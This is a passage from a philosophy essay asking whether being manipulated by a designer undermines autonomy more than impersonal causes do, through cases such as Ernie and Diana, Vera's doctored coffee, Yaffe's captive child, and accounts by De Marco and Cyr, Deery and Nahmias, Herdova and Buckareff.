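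Now suppose that a signal affects Plum no more than a provoking remark from a friend would. Plum is then responsible, even if a manipulator sends the signal. De Marco doesn't find this hard to accept, because the signal either engages Plum's capacities or changes him only slightly. The dilemma disappears once we specify which version of the case we mean.

I think De Marco has the better argument here, but his conclusion is modest. He claims only that the machine gives bypassing theorists no reason to give up their view. A Plum whom a manipulator nudges slightly all his life is still a hard case, because a bypassing view treats him just like a Plum who receives the same weak signals at random, as long as the effects and the chances to resist are the same. De Marco points out that many of us already live a milder version of the manipulated life, since advertisers and product designers repeatedly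 push us towards the same purchase. Anyone who is sure that the manipulated life is worse than the one with random signals needs an explanation other than bypassing.

De Marco and Cyr describe an accident that makes a planner's presence look less important. Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that can rewrite people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal strikes Claudia, a gentle stranger on a passing bus. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In a second version, Claudia is the victim Mac was driving to see, and he would have used the machine on her later if the cup had not fallen. De Marco and Cyr find it strange to suppose that Claudia's responsibility depends on which version is true, since the same signal has the same effect on her in both.

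### Why bypassing can't explain Ernie

Ernie's case is harder for bypassing views. Diana finished her work before he was born, so he had no capacities for her to bypass. Once his capacities developed, they worked exactly as Bernie's did. If Ernie is less autonomous than Bernie, a bypassing theorist can't explain why. Restricting the view to settled characters doesn't help, because it exempts everything that happens before a person has a character, which includes Diana's work as well as genes and childhood influences.

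The simplest reply is to agree with Fischer that Ernie is responsible and Sally isn't. It also helps a little that De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case like Ernie's in a world without determinism. They say it is hard to develop that case so that the victim meets the usual requirements for free choice but still doesn't seem responsible. Paru's case, by contrast, works without determinism. Some of the unease about Ernie may therefore be unease about determinism, which affects Bernie just as much. But it could also come from Diana's certainty about the outcome, which chance would remove.

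The table shows who is responsible according to each position. It simplifies a little, since on some manipulator-focused views a manipulated person is less responsible rather than not responsible at all.

| | Sally (psychologists) | Natalie (storm) | Ernie (Diana) | Bernie (ordinary conception) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Pereboom** | No | No | No | No |
| **Bypassing views** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
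| **Manipulator-focused views** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the manipulator-focused views distinguish a designed case from its natural counterpart, but they have the drawback of implying that Natalie is fully responsible. De Marco and Cyr think every existing view has some counterintuitive implication. They suspect that Ernie's case is why most recent proposals focus on the manipulator.

Someone who wants to keep all four popular verdicts could still combine the two approaches. Bypassing might then explain why Sally and Natalie lose autonomy, but it wouldn't support the case against designers. That case has to depend on something that psychologists and goddesses do and storms don't.

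## Does it matter that the influence is hidden?

Sally was asleep when the psychologists changed her, Ernie has never heard of the goddess Diana, and Vera would have poured the coffee away if she had known what her cousin had put in it. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011) notes that philosophers usually assume the manipulator in such cases works covertly. Perhaps a designer seems worse than a storm because of this secrecy.

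Robert Kane called this kind of power covert non-constraining control. Someone who threatens you makes you act against your wishes, and you know it. A covert non-constraining controller gets you to want what he wants you to want, without your knowing, so you go along gladly. Kane's example, which Murray and Lombrozo (2017) mention, comes from *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a community whose planners have arranged what the residents want and leave them free to do as they please.

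In the novel, the community's founder happily explains the training to visitors. If a resident overheard him, the control would no longer be covert, but that would seem to change little. If her upbringing left her autonomous, she was autonomous before she heard about it, and if it didn't, learning about it may not make her so, because she would judge the training by values it gave her. Besides, Kane was arguing against compatibilism, not trying to show that planners undermine autonomy more than natural causes do.

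Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, rely more heavily on secrecy. They write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning that someone intentionally influences another person's decision in a way that person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover if she tried. Usually the manipulator exploits some weakness in how that person makes decisions. Nutrition labels aren't manipulative in this sense, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria might be, because it is meant to influence customers without their noticing.

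On their view, hidden influence harms autonomy because it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen and make them act for reasons that aren't authentically theirs. Persuasion and coercion are open, so the target can take them into account. Once Vera knows that her cousin wants her to move, she can treat that as one more fact to consider.

### The influence, the mechanism and the purpose

Suppose the cousin leaves magazines about cottages on Vera's table instead of doctoring her coffee. Vera notices the magazines and knows that pictures of gardens make her want a garden, but she doesn't know that her cousin wants the flat. Here only the purpose is hidden. The surgeon who quotes a death rate hides the mechanism, even if his patient can tell what he is hoping for. With the coffee, Vera doesn't even know that she is being influenced. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) lists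 other things a person might not know, such as who is behind an influence and why they chose this method over another.

Genes and culture are at least as well hidden as the coffee, and the leak is just as secret until somebody reports it. Vera can't feel her genes affecting her, and a woman who grew up among people who admire solitude may take that admiration for good sense. A blood test might detect the compound, but no test would show why crowds have always tired her. If an influence undermined autonomy whenever people failed to notice it or understand how it worked, almost nobody would be autonomous.

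The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general argument that has the same problem. Many philosophers think autonomy requires critical self-reflection, and an influence that a person doesn't notice seems to escape her reflection too. But this applies to the leak and to much of what made Vera who she is, as well as to the coffee.

Susser and colleagues argue that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it makes a person opaque to himself. In their example, a bad habit that someone has fought all his life suddenly disappears. He would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious. But nobody in the example removes the habit, and he would understand himself no better if a virus had done it.

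One could reply that people expect hidden natural causes, such as moods and genes, and make allowances for them, but don't expect anyone to tamper with their drinks. This reply helps with temperament but not with the leak, because Vera expects neither a faulty valve nor a treacherous cousin.

Only a hidden purpose distinguishes the coffee from all the impersonal causes, since they have no purpose to hide. This fits the common view that manipulation must be intentional. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) repeats Marcia Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone apologizes for manipulating you but says she had no idea she was doing it. Kate Manne, though, thinks people can manipulate others unwittingly. If she is right, a manipulator's purpose may be hidden even from the manipulator, but it is still a person's purpose.

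### Why would a hidden purpose matter?

The coffee also differs from the leak in ways that nobody thinks affect Vera's autonomy, such as its temperature. We still need a reason to believe that a hidden purpose does affect it.

The best reason to think hiding matters is that someone with a secret can respond to attempts to uncover it. Suppose Vera starts to wonder why she has stopped liking people. If the leak is to blame, she can see a doctor, compare notes with her neighbours or read the local paper, and the leak won't change in response. If her cousin is to blame, the cousin may work harder to mislead her as she checks more carefully, by telling her that everyone gets like this at forty, talking her out of a blood test, or throwing away the bottle.

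However, not every designer behaves like this. A cousin who doctors one cup and then moves to Australia does nothing to obstruct Vera's enquiries. And some natural causes do prevent people from finding out what has happened to them. For example, a stroke patient with anosognosia may be unable to recognise that his arm is paralysed, and may explain away the evidence when a doctor points it out.

People can also hide an influence that nobody designed. Suppose the managers of the chemical works discover the leak. To avoid a lawsuit, they bribe an inspector, alter their records and pay a doctor to tell residents that they are suffering from stress. They never tried to change what Vera wants, so the leak is still an impersonal cause of her desire. But they frustrate her enquiries as a careful cousin would. Vera is worse off than if they had been honest about the leak, and roughly as badly off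 as she is with the coffee. The cover-up causes the extra harm, whether or not anyone planned the desire.

A hidden purpose can affect Vera's other choices too. If she asks her cousin whether to sell the flat, or lets her cousin have it cheaply out of gratitude, she is relying on a false belief about her cousin's motives. Like the voters who trusted Jones, she would decide better if she knew the truth. She loses control over what happens to the flat, but that doesn't show that her wish for a quiet life isn't her own.

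### Manipulators who hide nothing

Some manipulation is open, as the nagging teenager and the sighing mother showed. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects more cases. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In a case from Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking so that she will lose a promotion to him, and he succeeds. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, had no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why, but she begins to have doubts anyway.

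Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases like these the manipulator has usually tried to hide what he is doing and failed. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the nagging teenager isn't trying to hide the nagging.

Two other philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say that the manipulator hides his intention. Radim Belohrad claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. In Cohen's reconstruction, this claim is the first step in Belohrad's argument that all manipulation involves deception. Gregory Whitfield sets a weaker condition, that a manipulator uses methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions towards the target. Janice's father might meet this condition, since he could insist that he was only telling her how he felt.

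According to the encyclopedia, though, the teenager's intention is perfectly clear, and so is the intention of adolescents who pressure a friend to smoke. It isn't obvious that their tactics would stop working, or stop being manipulative, if they couldn't deny their intentions. Whitfield's reply therefore covers some guilt trips but probably not nagging or peer pressure.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a car salesman hasn't manipulated a customer who sees through his flattery. Klenk thinks that whether an action is manipulative should depend on what the salesman does, not on whether the customer notices. This objection has some force against a definition of manipulation, although a defender could say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed. It is much weaker against a claim about autonomy, because how far the customer governs her own choice should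 depend partly on what she notices.

The recovering alcoholic is a more serious problem for the view that secrecy explains the loss of autonomy. She knows what her colleague is doing and why, and she still loses control of her drinking. An influence can therefore damage autonomy without being hidden, though secrecy could still make it more damaging.

### Telling people about the nudge

If secrecy matters in this way, telling people about an influence should change what they choose, or at least how they feel about choosing it. Researchers have tested this mostly with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without significantly restricting their options or changing their financial incentives. (Others have run similar tests by labelling AI-written messages.) In 2009 Luc Bovens suggested that nudges "work best in the dark".

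In a common type of experiment, researchers ask participants in an online study whether they will answer some extra questions for no pay, with "yes" already selected. Some participants also see a message explaining that the researchers chose this default to encourage them to agree. The researchers then compare how many people say yes with and without the message.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges influenced behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's reactions, such as how satisfied they were with their choice or whether they felt the nudge threatened their freedom.

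The small improvement may not be real. Most of the corrections for publication bias removed it, although one raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. Some of the messages asked participants to help the researchers, which may have increased compliance for reasons unrelated to openness. Still, the evidence doesn't support Bovens's suggestion that nudges need secrecy.

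Among experiments on defaults in which the choice had real consequences, Michaelsen found only one where disclosing the nudge made it less effective. In that experiment, disclosure lowered the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Studies that asked people how autonomous they felt found no change when researchers disclosed the nudge.

These experiments have serious limitations. In several of them, about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed the preselected option without help, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out. The informed and uninformed groups therefore differed less than intended. Participants also often depend on the researchers to approve their work, so they may comply once they know what the researchers want.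 About 88% of the effects in the meta-analysis involved defaults, and only two came from field experiments, both about food. Most of the choices required little sacrifice, and someone who barely minds answering a few more questions has little reason to resist.

Few of the nudges had a purpose that people would strongly object to, and none resembled the cousin's plan for the flat. One experiment by Mary Steffel and colleagues, which Michaelsen describes, suggests that the purpose might matter. Participants imagined choosing features for an apartment. Disclosing the default made them choose fewer luxury features, but not fewer environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen speculates that people's responses to disclosure depend largely on whether the nudge fits their values and interests. A single experiment with imaginary apartments can't establish this, but it would make sense for people to resist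 mainly when they learn of a purpose they don't share.

If people choose the same thing and are just as happy with it after they understand the influence, the influence didn't depend on secrecy. It could still be harmful. The baby advertisements affect Zaire even though she knows all about them, and Susser and colleagues agree that notifying people of manipulation isn't enough to neutralise it. But if the advertisements reduce Zaire's autonomy, they do so because she finds them hard to resist, and they would be just as hard to resist if chance had put them on her screen.

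### What Vera loses by not knowing

In reply to Susser and colleagues, *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. Vera's case suggests how a manipulated person could remain autonomous. Suppose she never learns about the coffee. She rents a cottage for a winter and finds that she paints more there, as she has long wanted to. She can make the desire her own in this way without knowing where it came from.

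Now suppose Vera would have rejected the desire if she had known about the compound. She would have kept seeing her friends despite finding them tiresome, and perhaps looked for a treatment. Her cousin made sure she never suspected anything, so she sold the flat and moved. In this version the secrecy matters a great deal, because it deprived her of a fair chance to resist the desire. The managers who covered up the leak could have taken away the same chance.

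Secrecy therefore usually harms autonomy indirectly, by removing an opportunity to defend it. People who design an influence often have a motive to remove that opportunity, which is a good reason to be more wary of them than of impersonal causes. The philosopher Michael Garnett proposes testing whether the person influenced would repudiate the designer's intention. If Vera would repudiate her cousin's intention, she may have another complaint, but she could make it even if her cousin had hidden nothing. As far as secrecy is concerned, a designer can even be less of a threat than an impersonal cause. If the cousin confesses the next morning, Vera is in a better position to decide what to do about her new desire than a neighbour who never hears about the leak.

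## Does a controller who aims at a result close off lives that chance leaves open?

Vera's cousin wants a particular result, so she could have stirred in more of the compound if the first dose had been too weak. A leak would not have adjusted the dose. One dose was enough either way, so Vera's experiences were the same, and the two cases differ in what would have happened if that dose had failed.

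Gideon Yaffe argued in 2003 that differences like this explain why a controller threatens freedom more than bad luck does. De Marco and Cyr discuss his proposal alongside several later ones. Most of these philosophers write about freedom or responsibility, but they ask who settles how a life goes, so their answers might also explain a loss of autonomy.

### Two children in dark rooms

Yaffe imagines someone who shuts a young child in a dark room to make sure he grows up docile and never helps to overthrow a certain monarch. A second child grows up in the same conditions because of misfortune. Both become docile. But if the captive had begun to turn out differently, his captor would have intervened, whereas the second child would have been left to become a different sort of person. Yaffe concludes that the captive has fewer lives available to him. The captor tracks the child's pattern of response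 to reasons, meaning which considerations he notices and acts on, and so limits that pattern more strictly than neutral causes would.

Suppose there are 100 variations on the childhood, each with a small change, such as somebody forgetting to lock the door or a traveller talking to the boy through the wall. Under misfortune, the boy becomes docile in 30 of them. Under the captor, he becomes docile in 95, because the captor locks the door again and chases the traveller away. The captor has closed off 65 of the 70 other lives that misfortune left open. Now suppose the actual childhood was one of the 30 in which nothing interfered. On Yaffe's view, the captive is still less free than the victim of misfortune, even though the captor never had to correct anything and both boys spent the same years in the dark and grew into the same docile man.

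A captor who merely wants the result doesn't have this effect. In one version of Yaffe's case, the monarch is determined to prevent a rescue but can't control his servants well enough to stop one. Yaffe thinks this weak monarch does not undermine the boy's freedom. Under such a monarch, the boy might become docile in only 32 variations.

An impersonal cause can also close off lives. If a rockfall had trapped the child in a deep cave, he might have become docile in 95 variations because hardly anything could reach him. Nobody would have corrected his departures from a plan, but he would have had as few lives available as the captive. So if the captive is harmed by having few lives available, the child in the cave is harmed just as much. If the harm comes from being corrected instead, we need to know why it is worse to be confined to a few lives by a person's corrections than by a rockfall.

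Tracking doesn't require an intention either. Yaffe discusses a robotic tutor that can track a pupil's pattern of response to reasons even if it cannot form intentions. Such a machine might, for example, repeat a lesson in loyalty whenever the pupil gives a disloyal answer and move on when he gives a loyal one. Somebody presumably built the tutor, but the pupil would be no better off if a programming error had produced the lessons. Some natural processes work in a similar way. When people lose weight, their appetite tends to increase, which pushes their weight back up, but nobody arranged this to stop them from losing weight. If tracking undermines autonomy, some impersonal causes undermine it too.

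### Controllers who die and controllers who never act

De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator "online" if he monitors his victim, is ready to step in, and would probably succeed if he did. The captor is online, but Sally's psychologists need not be. De Marco and Cyr think dead manipulators tend to be offline, and if the psychologists all died right after implanting Chuck's values in Sally, she would seem no more responsible for killing her neighbour than if they had lived.

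One could reply that powerful manipulators do their tracking in advance. If the psychologists had foreseen an obstacle, they would have changed the plan, and if something had gone wrong during the procedure, they would have fixed it. On this reply, what matters is how well they could have secured the result, even if they no longer supervise it.

A famous case of Frankfurt's raises a different problem. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and will make him choose a certain option if he is about to choose anything else. Frank chooses that option on his own, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Many philosophers think Frank is responsible, since he would have deliberated and chosen the same way if nobody had been watching. But he has even fewer alternatives than the child in the dark room. Closing off someone's alternatives therefore can't be enough to take away his freedom.

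As a simple repair, De Marco and Cyr suggest requiring that the manipulator actually intervene. Yaffe's captor did, by putting the child in the room, but misfortune put the other child in a room too. If the intervention matters, the two children suffered equally, and if the captor's unused plans matter, Frank's freedom should be in doubt. Anyone who counts the captive as less free than both the other child and Frank has to explain why unused plans matter only when they accompany an intervention.

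### Plans, ideas and tools

Robyn Repko Waller makes the manipulator's intention central. As De Marco and Cyr set out her view, a person deserves less blame or praise for an action if three conditions hold:

1. Another agent effectively intends her to perform it.
2. That agent brings it about by intervening.
3. She did not intentionally bring it about that the agent had this intention.

On a weak reading, an intention is effective if it leads to the intended action, even by a fluke. On a stronger reading, the manipulator must bring the action about intentionally. The third condition prevents people from arranging their own excuses. For example, a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make him quit can still take credit for quitting. Waller's view distinguishes Ernie from Bernie, and it gives the right answer about Frank because the neuroscientist never intervenes.

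It also covers ordinary conversation. Suppose a friend tells Carl that he has been cranky lately and should eat a Snickers, and Carl eats one. All three conditions hold, so Carl deserves less blame than if he had thought of the Snickers himself. Waller points out that the difference may be very small. But many people think Ernie is much less responsible than Bernie, and the conditions don't explain why Ernie's case is so different from Carl's. Waller answers that Diana's design settles everything Ernie does. De Marco and Cyr reply that Diana might care about only one of his actions.

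For autonomy, the problem is worse. If the cousin had recommended the country and Vera had taken her advice, all three conditions would hold, yet few people would think Vera had lost any control over her life. Requiring that the influence also bypass her reason or change her drastically would not help, because the leak can do both.

Eric Christian Barnes connects freedom with creativity. He holds that someone acts with full freedom only if there is a nearby possible world, a way things could have gone with limited differences, in which he acts in a way his community has not communicated to him. To communicate an action is to grasp the idea of it, intend the other person to grasp it, and do something that transmits the information. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shaped his development. Ernie's ideas all come from her, whereas Bernie could do something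 nobody had given him the idea of doing.

This may capture part of what we value in running our own lives, but it is hard to apply to Ernie. Barnes says that dropping hints doesn't count as communicating an idea, and assembling a zygote seems even less like communicating one. De Marco and Cyr also ask which worlds count as nearby. If they include one in which Diana leaves the zygote alone, Ernie can be creative there and meets the condition after all.

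In *The importance of being Ernie* (2021), Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is akin to a tool, so that what he does is merely an extension of what Diana does. Herdova doesn't give a strict definition of a tool. She lists typical elements, and says that having enough of them can reduce or remove a person's freedom:

- Diana intentionally and covertly ensures, without Ernie's consent, that he acts in certain ways.
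- She has an interest in his acting in those ways.
- Without her intentional work, he would not have acted like this or had this character.
- If she had wanted him to do something else, he would have done it.
- She bypasses his reason, or arranges his situation or his faculties so that his reason recommends what she wants.
- The relationship is one-sided, because Ernie neither controls Diana nor allows her to do this.

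Vera fits the list less well than Ernie does, because the compound would have been no use if the cousin had wanted her to take up the trumpet. But De Marco and Cyr think Carl's induced snacks have every element except the third, which makes him look a lot like a tool even though a manipulator has barely affected him. Herdova could say the third element matters more than the others. But its important part is that the person would have had a different character without the interference, and that is equally true of Natalie after the storm.

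### Who is the source of Ernie's theft?

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias give the most precise account. They use interventionist theories of causation, on which, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. In their 2017 version of the story, Ernie finds a wallet containing $500 and its owner's ID, deliberates, and keeps the money. (They call Ernie Manny and Bernie Danny.) Diana's decision and Ernie's decision both cause the theft, since changing either would have prevented it. Deery and Nahmias ask which decision is the source of the theft.

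Tierney and Glick's answer in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* distinguishes a cause's reliability from its stability. A cause is reliable to the extent that we can predict how changing it would change the effect. When a champion darts player aims at a different part of the board, we can predict where the dart will land, so her decisions are reliable causes of her results, unlike a beginner's. A cause is stable to the extent that it would still produce its effect if background conditions changed. A shot to the heart is a more stable cause of death than a shot to the leg, because a person with a leg wound may survive if help is nearby.

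Let X and W be two causes of an effect Y, and let C be the background conditions. According to Deery and Nahmias, X has a stronger relation to Y than W does if and only if:

1. With C fixed, X's relation to Y predicts Y under a wider range of changes to X than W's relation does under changes to W.
2. X's relation to Y predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes to C.

The source of Y is the prior cause with the strongest relation to it, although two causes can tie. A person is fully free and responsible in acting only if the source of his action lies in his own psychology, specifically in the capacities that compatibilists think free action requires.

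Deery and Nahmias accept that reliability alone doesn't separate Diana from Ernie, so their argument depends on stability. Suppose that just after Ernie decides to keep the money, his sister texts that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets about the wallet and walks away. Ernie could not have allowed for the text when he made his decision, because he knew nothing about it. Diana would have foreseen it and made his zygote differently so that he would still steal the money. Her decision therefore leads to the theft in more circumstances than his does, which makes her the source. Nobody planned Bernie's theft, and no earlier cause is connected to it as stably as his own decision, so he is the source.

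According to Tierney and Glick, Marius Usher objects that Diana finishes her work thirty years before the theft, so she can't do anything about it if we change the weather on the day. Tierney and Glick reply that we should instead imagine a world in which it was always going to rain that day. In that world, Diana would have known about the rain and planned for it.

Their reply is a good defence of the claim that Diana's decision is a stable cause, but it doesn't show that Ernie has fewer options than Bernie. If we keep Ernie's zygote fixed and change only the events of that afternoon, the text distracts him just as it would distract Bernie. The man who gets the text and still steals the money grew from a zygote that Diana built differently. Facts about this other man are evidence of Diana's power, but not much evidence of what Ernie himself could have done.

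Diana's certainty about the future also makes her unusual. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. They think a manipulator in a deterministic world needs such predictions even to have the right sort of intention. De Marco and Cyr consider this requirement too demanding, because people often carry out long-term plans even though they cannot foresee everything.

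In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd asks why Diana isn't nervous, since if she had given Ernie free will, she should worry that he might not use it as she would like. Todd takes her calm as a sign that Ernie isn't free to do otherwise. But a goddess who knew just as much about Bernie, and had no part in making him, could be equally calm about what he will do. The calm comes from knowledge, so it can't show that being designed makes Ernie less free than Bernie.

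### A boss, an assassin and a pothole

One cause can be more reliable while another is more stable. In Tierney and Glick's example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin poisons the man's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen another day or method and the murder would have changed accordingly. The boss decided only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable, because the assassin would probably go through with a paid job even if she had a cold, and the boss could hire somebody else if she failed.

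Neither decision is both more reliable and more stable than the other, so on a strict reading the murder has no source and neither person is responsible for it. Tierney and Glick consider several ways to avoid this result:

- If being either the most reliable or the most stable cause is enough, both the boss and the assassin are sources. But Ernie's decision is as reliable as Diana's, so he is a source too, and the difference between him and Bernie disappears.
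- If reliability takes priority, the boss is not responsible.
- If stability takes priority, a driver who crashes at a pothole because he was culpably distracted may not be responsible, since the pothole could be the more stable cause of the crash.
- If being a source comes in degrees, Ernie and Bernie are sources of their thefts to the same degree. Diana is more of a source than Ernie, but this doesn't make him less of one.

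We could insist that everyone's shares add up to a fixed total, so that Diana's share reduces Ernie's. Tierney and Glick point out that any additional cause, however weak, would then reduce his share too. Many philosophers also think that several people can each be fully responsible for something they did together.

The last item in the list raises a problem for any attempt to explain autonomy by comparing causes. A woman doesn't get shorter when someone taller enters the room. Similarly, Ernie's connection to his own action is the same whether or not Diana has a stronger one. Tierney and Glick think the comparison is still useful for deciding where to intervene. Someone who wanted to prevent the theft would do better to persuade Diana than Ernie.

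### When the plan goes wrong

De Marco and Cyr test these accounts with manipulators whose plans go wrong. In one case, Sally kills George as the psychologists intended, but another neighbour, Henry, sees her getting rid of the body, so she kills him too, which the psychologists neither intended nor foresaw. In another case, the psychologists mean to operate on a woman called Hallie but go to the wrong address and change Sally instead. If Sally isn't responsible in the original story, it would be odd if these mistakes made her responsible.

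In a third case, a neurosurgeon attempting this kind of surgery for the first time tries to turn Nelida, who is as sweet as Sally was, into a killer. He succeeds, and she kills her neighbour Juan. Most of his later patients die on the operating table, while one survivor can't stop petting penguins and another thinks she is a kite. His success with Nelida was pure luck, and he would probably have failed if he had intended something slightly different or if conditions had changed a little. On Deery and Nahmias's account, the source of the killing is therefore Nelida's own decision. They accept a similar result in a case of their own, partly because of survey evidence that De Marco and Cyr find weak.

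In another case, Mac's coffee cup falls on his machine, which then changes Claudia as her bus passes. The table shows whether the victim is less responsible according to each view. De Marco and Cyr do not discuss every combination, so some entries are inferences from the conditions each view sets.

| | Manipulators die at once | Unplanned extra killing | Wrong target | Lucky beginner | Mac's accident | Frank, with no intervention |
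|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected verdict** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Yaffe** | Perhaps | Probably | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes, unless amended |
| **Waller** | Yes | No | No | Yes, on the weak reading | No | No |
| **Barnes** | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| **Herdova** | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Perhaps slightly |
| **Deery and Nahmias** | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | No | No, but disputed |
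| **Bypassing views** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bypassing views do well because in every column except Frank's, something has drastically changed the victim's values without engaging her reason. A defender of the other views could accept this and still claim that a controller makes things worse. Bypassing would then explain most of what happened to Sally, and the psychologists' control would take away a little more of her freedom. The extra killing and the wrong target don't refute this more modest claim.

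Mac's accident is a better test of this idea, because the same signal hits Claudia whether or not she was his intended victim. If she was a passing stranger, even a slight change on the road would have spared her, so on Deery and Nahmias's account she is the source of what she does. If Mac was already on his way to change her, he would have used the machine on her later anyway, so his decision seems to be the source of what she does. Yaffe's view may also treat the two versions differently. But it is hard to see how Mac's plan alone could make Claudia less free.

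De Marco and Cyr add a version in which Tom, who has a similar machine, hits the rumble strip while Mac is on his way to Claudia's house. When Mac arrives, he finds nothing left for him to do. It would be strange if Claudia's responsibility depended on whether Mac or Tom had hit the strip.

### Taking over a decision

In all these cases, the manipulators finish their work before the victim decides what to do. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, considers manipulators who interfere with the decision itself. In a later version of the story about remote-controlled Plum, the neuroscientists press a button just before he starts deliberating, which makes him reason selfishly enough to ensure that he decides to kill White. Pereboom thinks Plum still acts as a genuine agent, although he isn't responsible, but Buckareff thinks Plum doesn't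 really make a decision at all.

His argument starts from the idea that an intentional action has to come about in the right way. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. In an example of Christopher Peacocke's, a neurophysiologist detects what someone intends to do and produces the nerve signals for the matching movement. The person moves as he intended, but the neurophysiologist decided whether the movement would happen.

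Buckareff argues that Plum's case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind about White, and the neuroscientists step in to ensure that he makes it up the way they want. The causal route from his intention to the result passes through their intentions, and they guide it. A brain implant need not undermine Plum's agency, since one that replaced damaged tissue and let him make up his own mind would work as part of him. Even the neuroscientists could play this role if they had pledged to help him do whatever he wanted. But a computer they had programmed to enforce their plan would undermine his agency just as they do.

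If Buckareff is right, direct control clearly reduces autonomy, since Plum can't govern his life by decisions he doesn't make. But Buckareff limits the argument to direct manipulation and leaves Ernie's case open. The argument doesn't obviously cover Vera either, because she does the deliberating herself, and her cousin has already washed up the cup by the time she thinks about moving.

Even in Plum's case, it isn't clear that the neuroscientists' intention makes the difference. Pereboom compares pressing the button with hearing that the home team has lost, which might also make someone more selfish for a while. Buckareff answers that the disappointed fan is responding to something in his environment, and nobody is guiding him towards a chosen result. But a sudden fall in blood sugar could make Plum just as selfish at the same moment, without his responding to anything in his environment.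 If Plum still makes his own decision when his blood sugar falls, it is hard to see why he doesn't when someone presses the button. If he makes no decision in either case, an impersonal cause can destroy his agency too.

Buckareff would say that adding another agent's powers changes the kind of process, much as an antidote turns a poisoning into a failed poisoning. But an antidote also changes what happens to the person who drank the poison, whereas replacing the fall in blood sugar with a button need not change anything in Plum's deliberation.

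### Why should lives that nobody leads matter?

Unrealized alternatives can matter to the life someone actually leads, though Frank's case might suggest that they never do. Self-government depends partly on abilities, and whether someone has an ability depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances. For example, Vera's approval of her desire for solitude gives her little control over it if she would still have had the desire after rejecting it.

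Suppose the cousin watches Vera closely and adds more of the compound to her coffee whenever Vera starts to miss her friends. Vera can't get rid of the desire by thinking about it, however carefully she does so. The cousin has taken away her fair chance to revise it, and she is less autonomous for as long as this goes on. A natural process that restored the desire just as effectively would have the same effect.

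Suppose instead that the cousin would have given her a second dose if the first had failed, but the first one worked and the cousin has moved to Australia. Her desire was once harder to avoid than if it had come from the leak, but it is no harder to revise now. The same is true of the two docile men if they have left their dark rooms and nobody is watching them. They respond to the same reasons and can change in the same ways. The captor closed off more possible childhoods than misfortune did, but the captive has no fewer possible lives ahead of him than the other man.

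A controller can also choose someone's values without limiting her actions, or do the reverse. Cyr, in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, discusses Matt King's example of a businesswoman whose brainwashers give her both strong ambition and concern for other people. On the way to a meeting, she sees a mugging and is equally likely to stop or hurry on. Cyr says that the brainwashers have manipulated her options without manipulating her into a particular action. She may control whether she stops, but the two values she is choosing between are still not her own, which counting her available actions would not show.

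In the remaining case, the cousin stands ready with another dose but never needs it. Perhaps Vera embraces the desire because solitude gives her time to paint. Like Frank, she would have reached the same conclusion with nobody watching. Her desire seems to be her own, although she couldn't have got rid of it if she had wanted to. Some philosophers think that being in another person's power like this takes away freedom even if that person never acts. Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015), for instance, defends a distinct form of freedom that he calls social autonomy. But the claim that Vera lacks freedom in this sense is about her relationship with her cousin, and it needs a separate argument.

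Tracking gives us a practical reason to worry more about people than about leaks. Natural processes usually correct departures in only a few ways, which someone who understands them may work around, but a determined person can change tactics. If Vera gives up coffee, her cousin can put the compound in the soup. This makes her desire harder to escape, so she no longer has the same opportunities as someone who breathed in the leak. The no-difference claim applies only when two people have the same capacities, including the capacity to revise what they want. It therefore allows that the cousin who switches to soup does more damage than the leak, and that the cousin in Australia does not.

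## Is being subject to another's will a loss of autonomy in itself?

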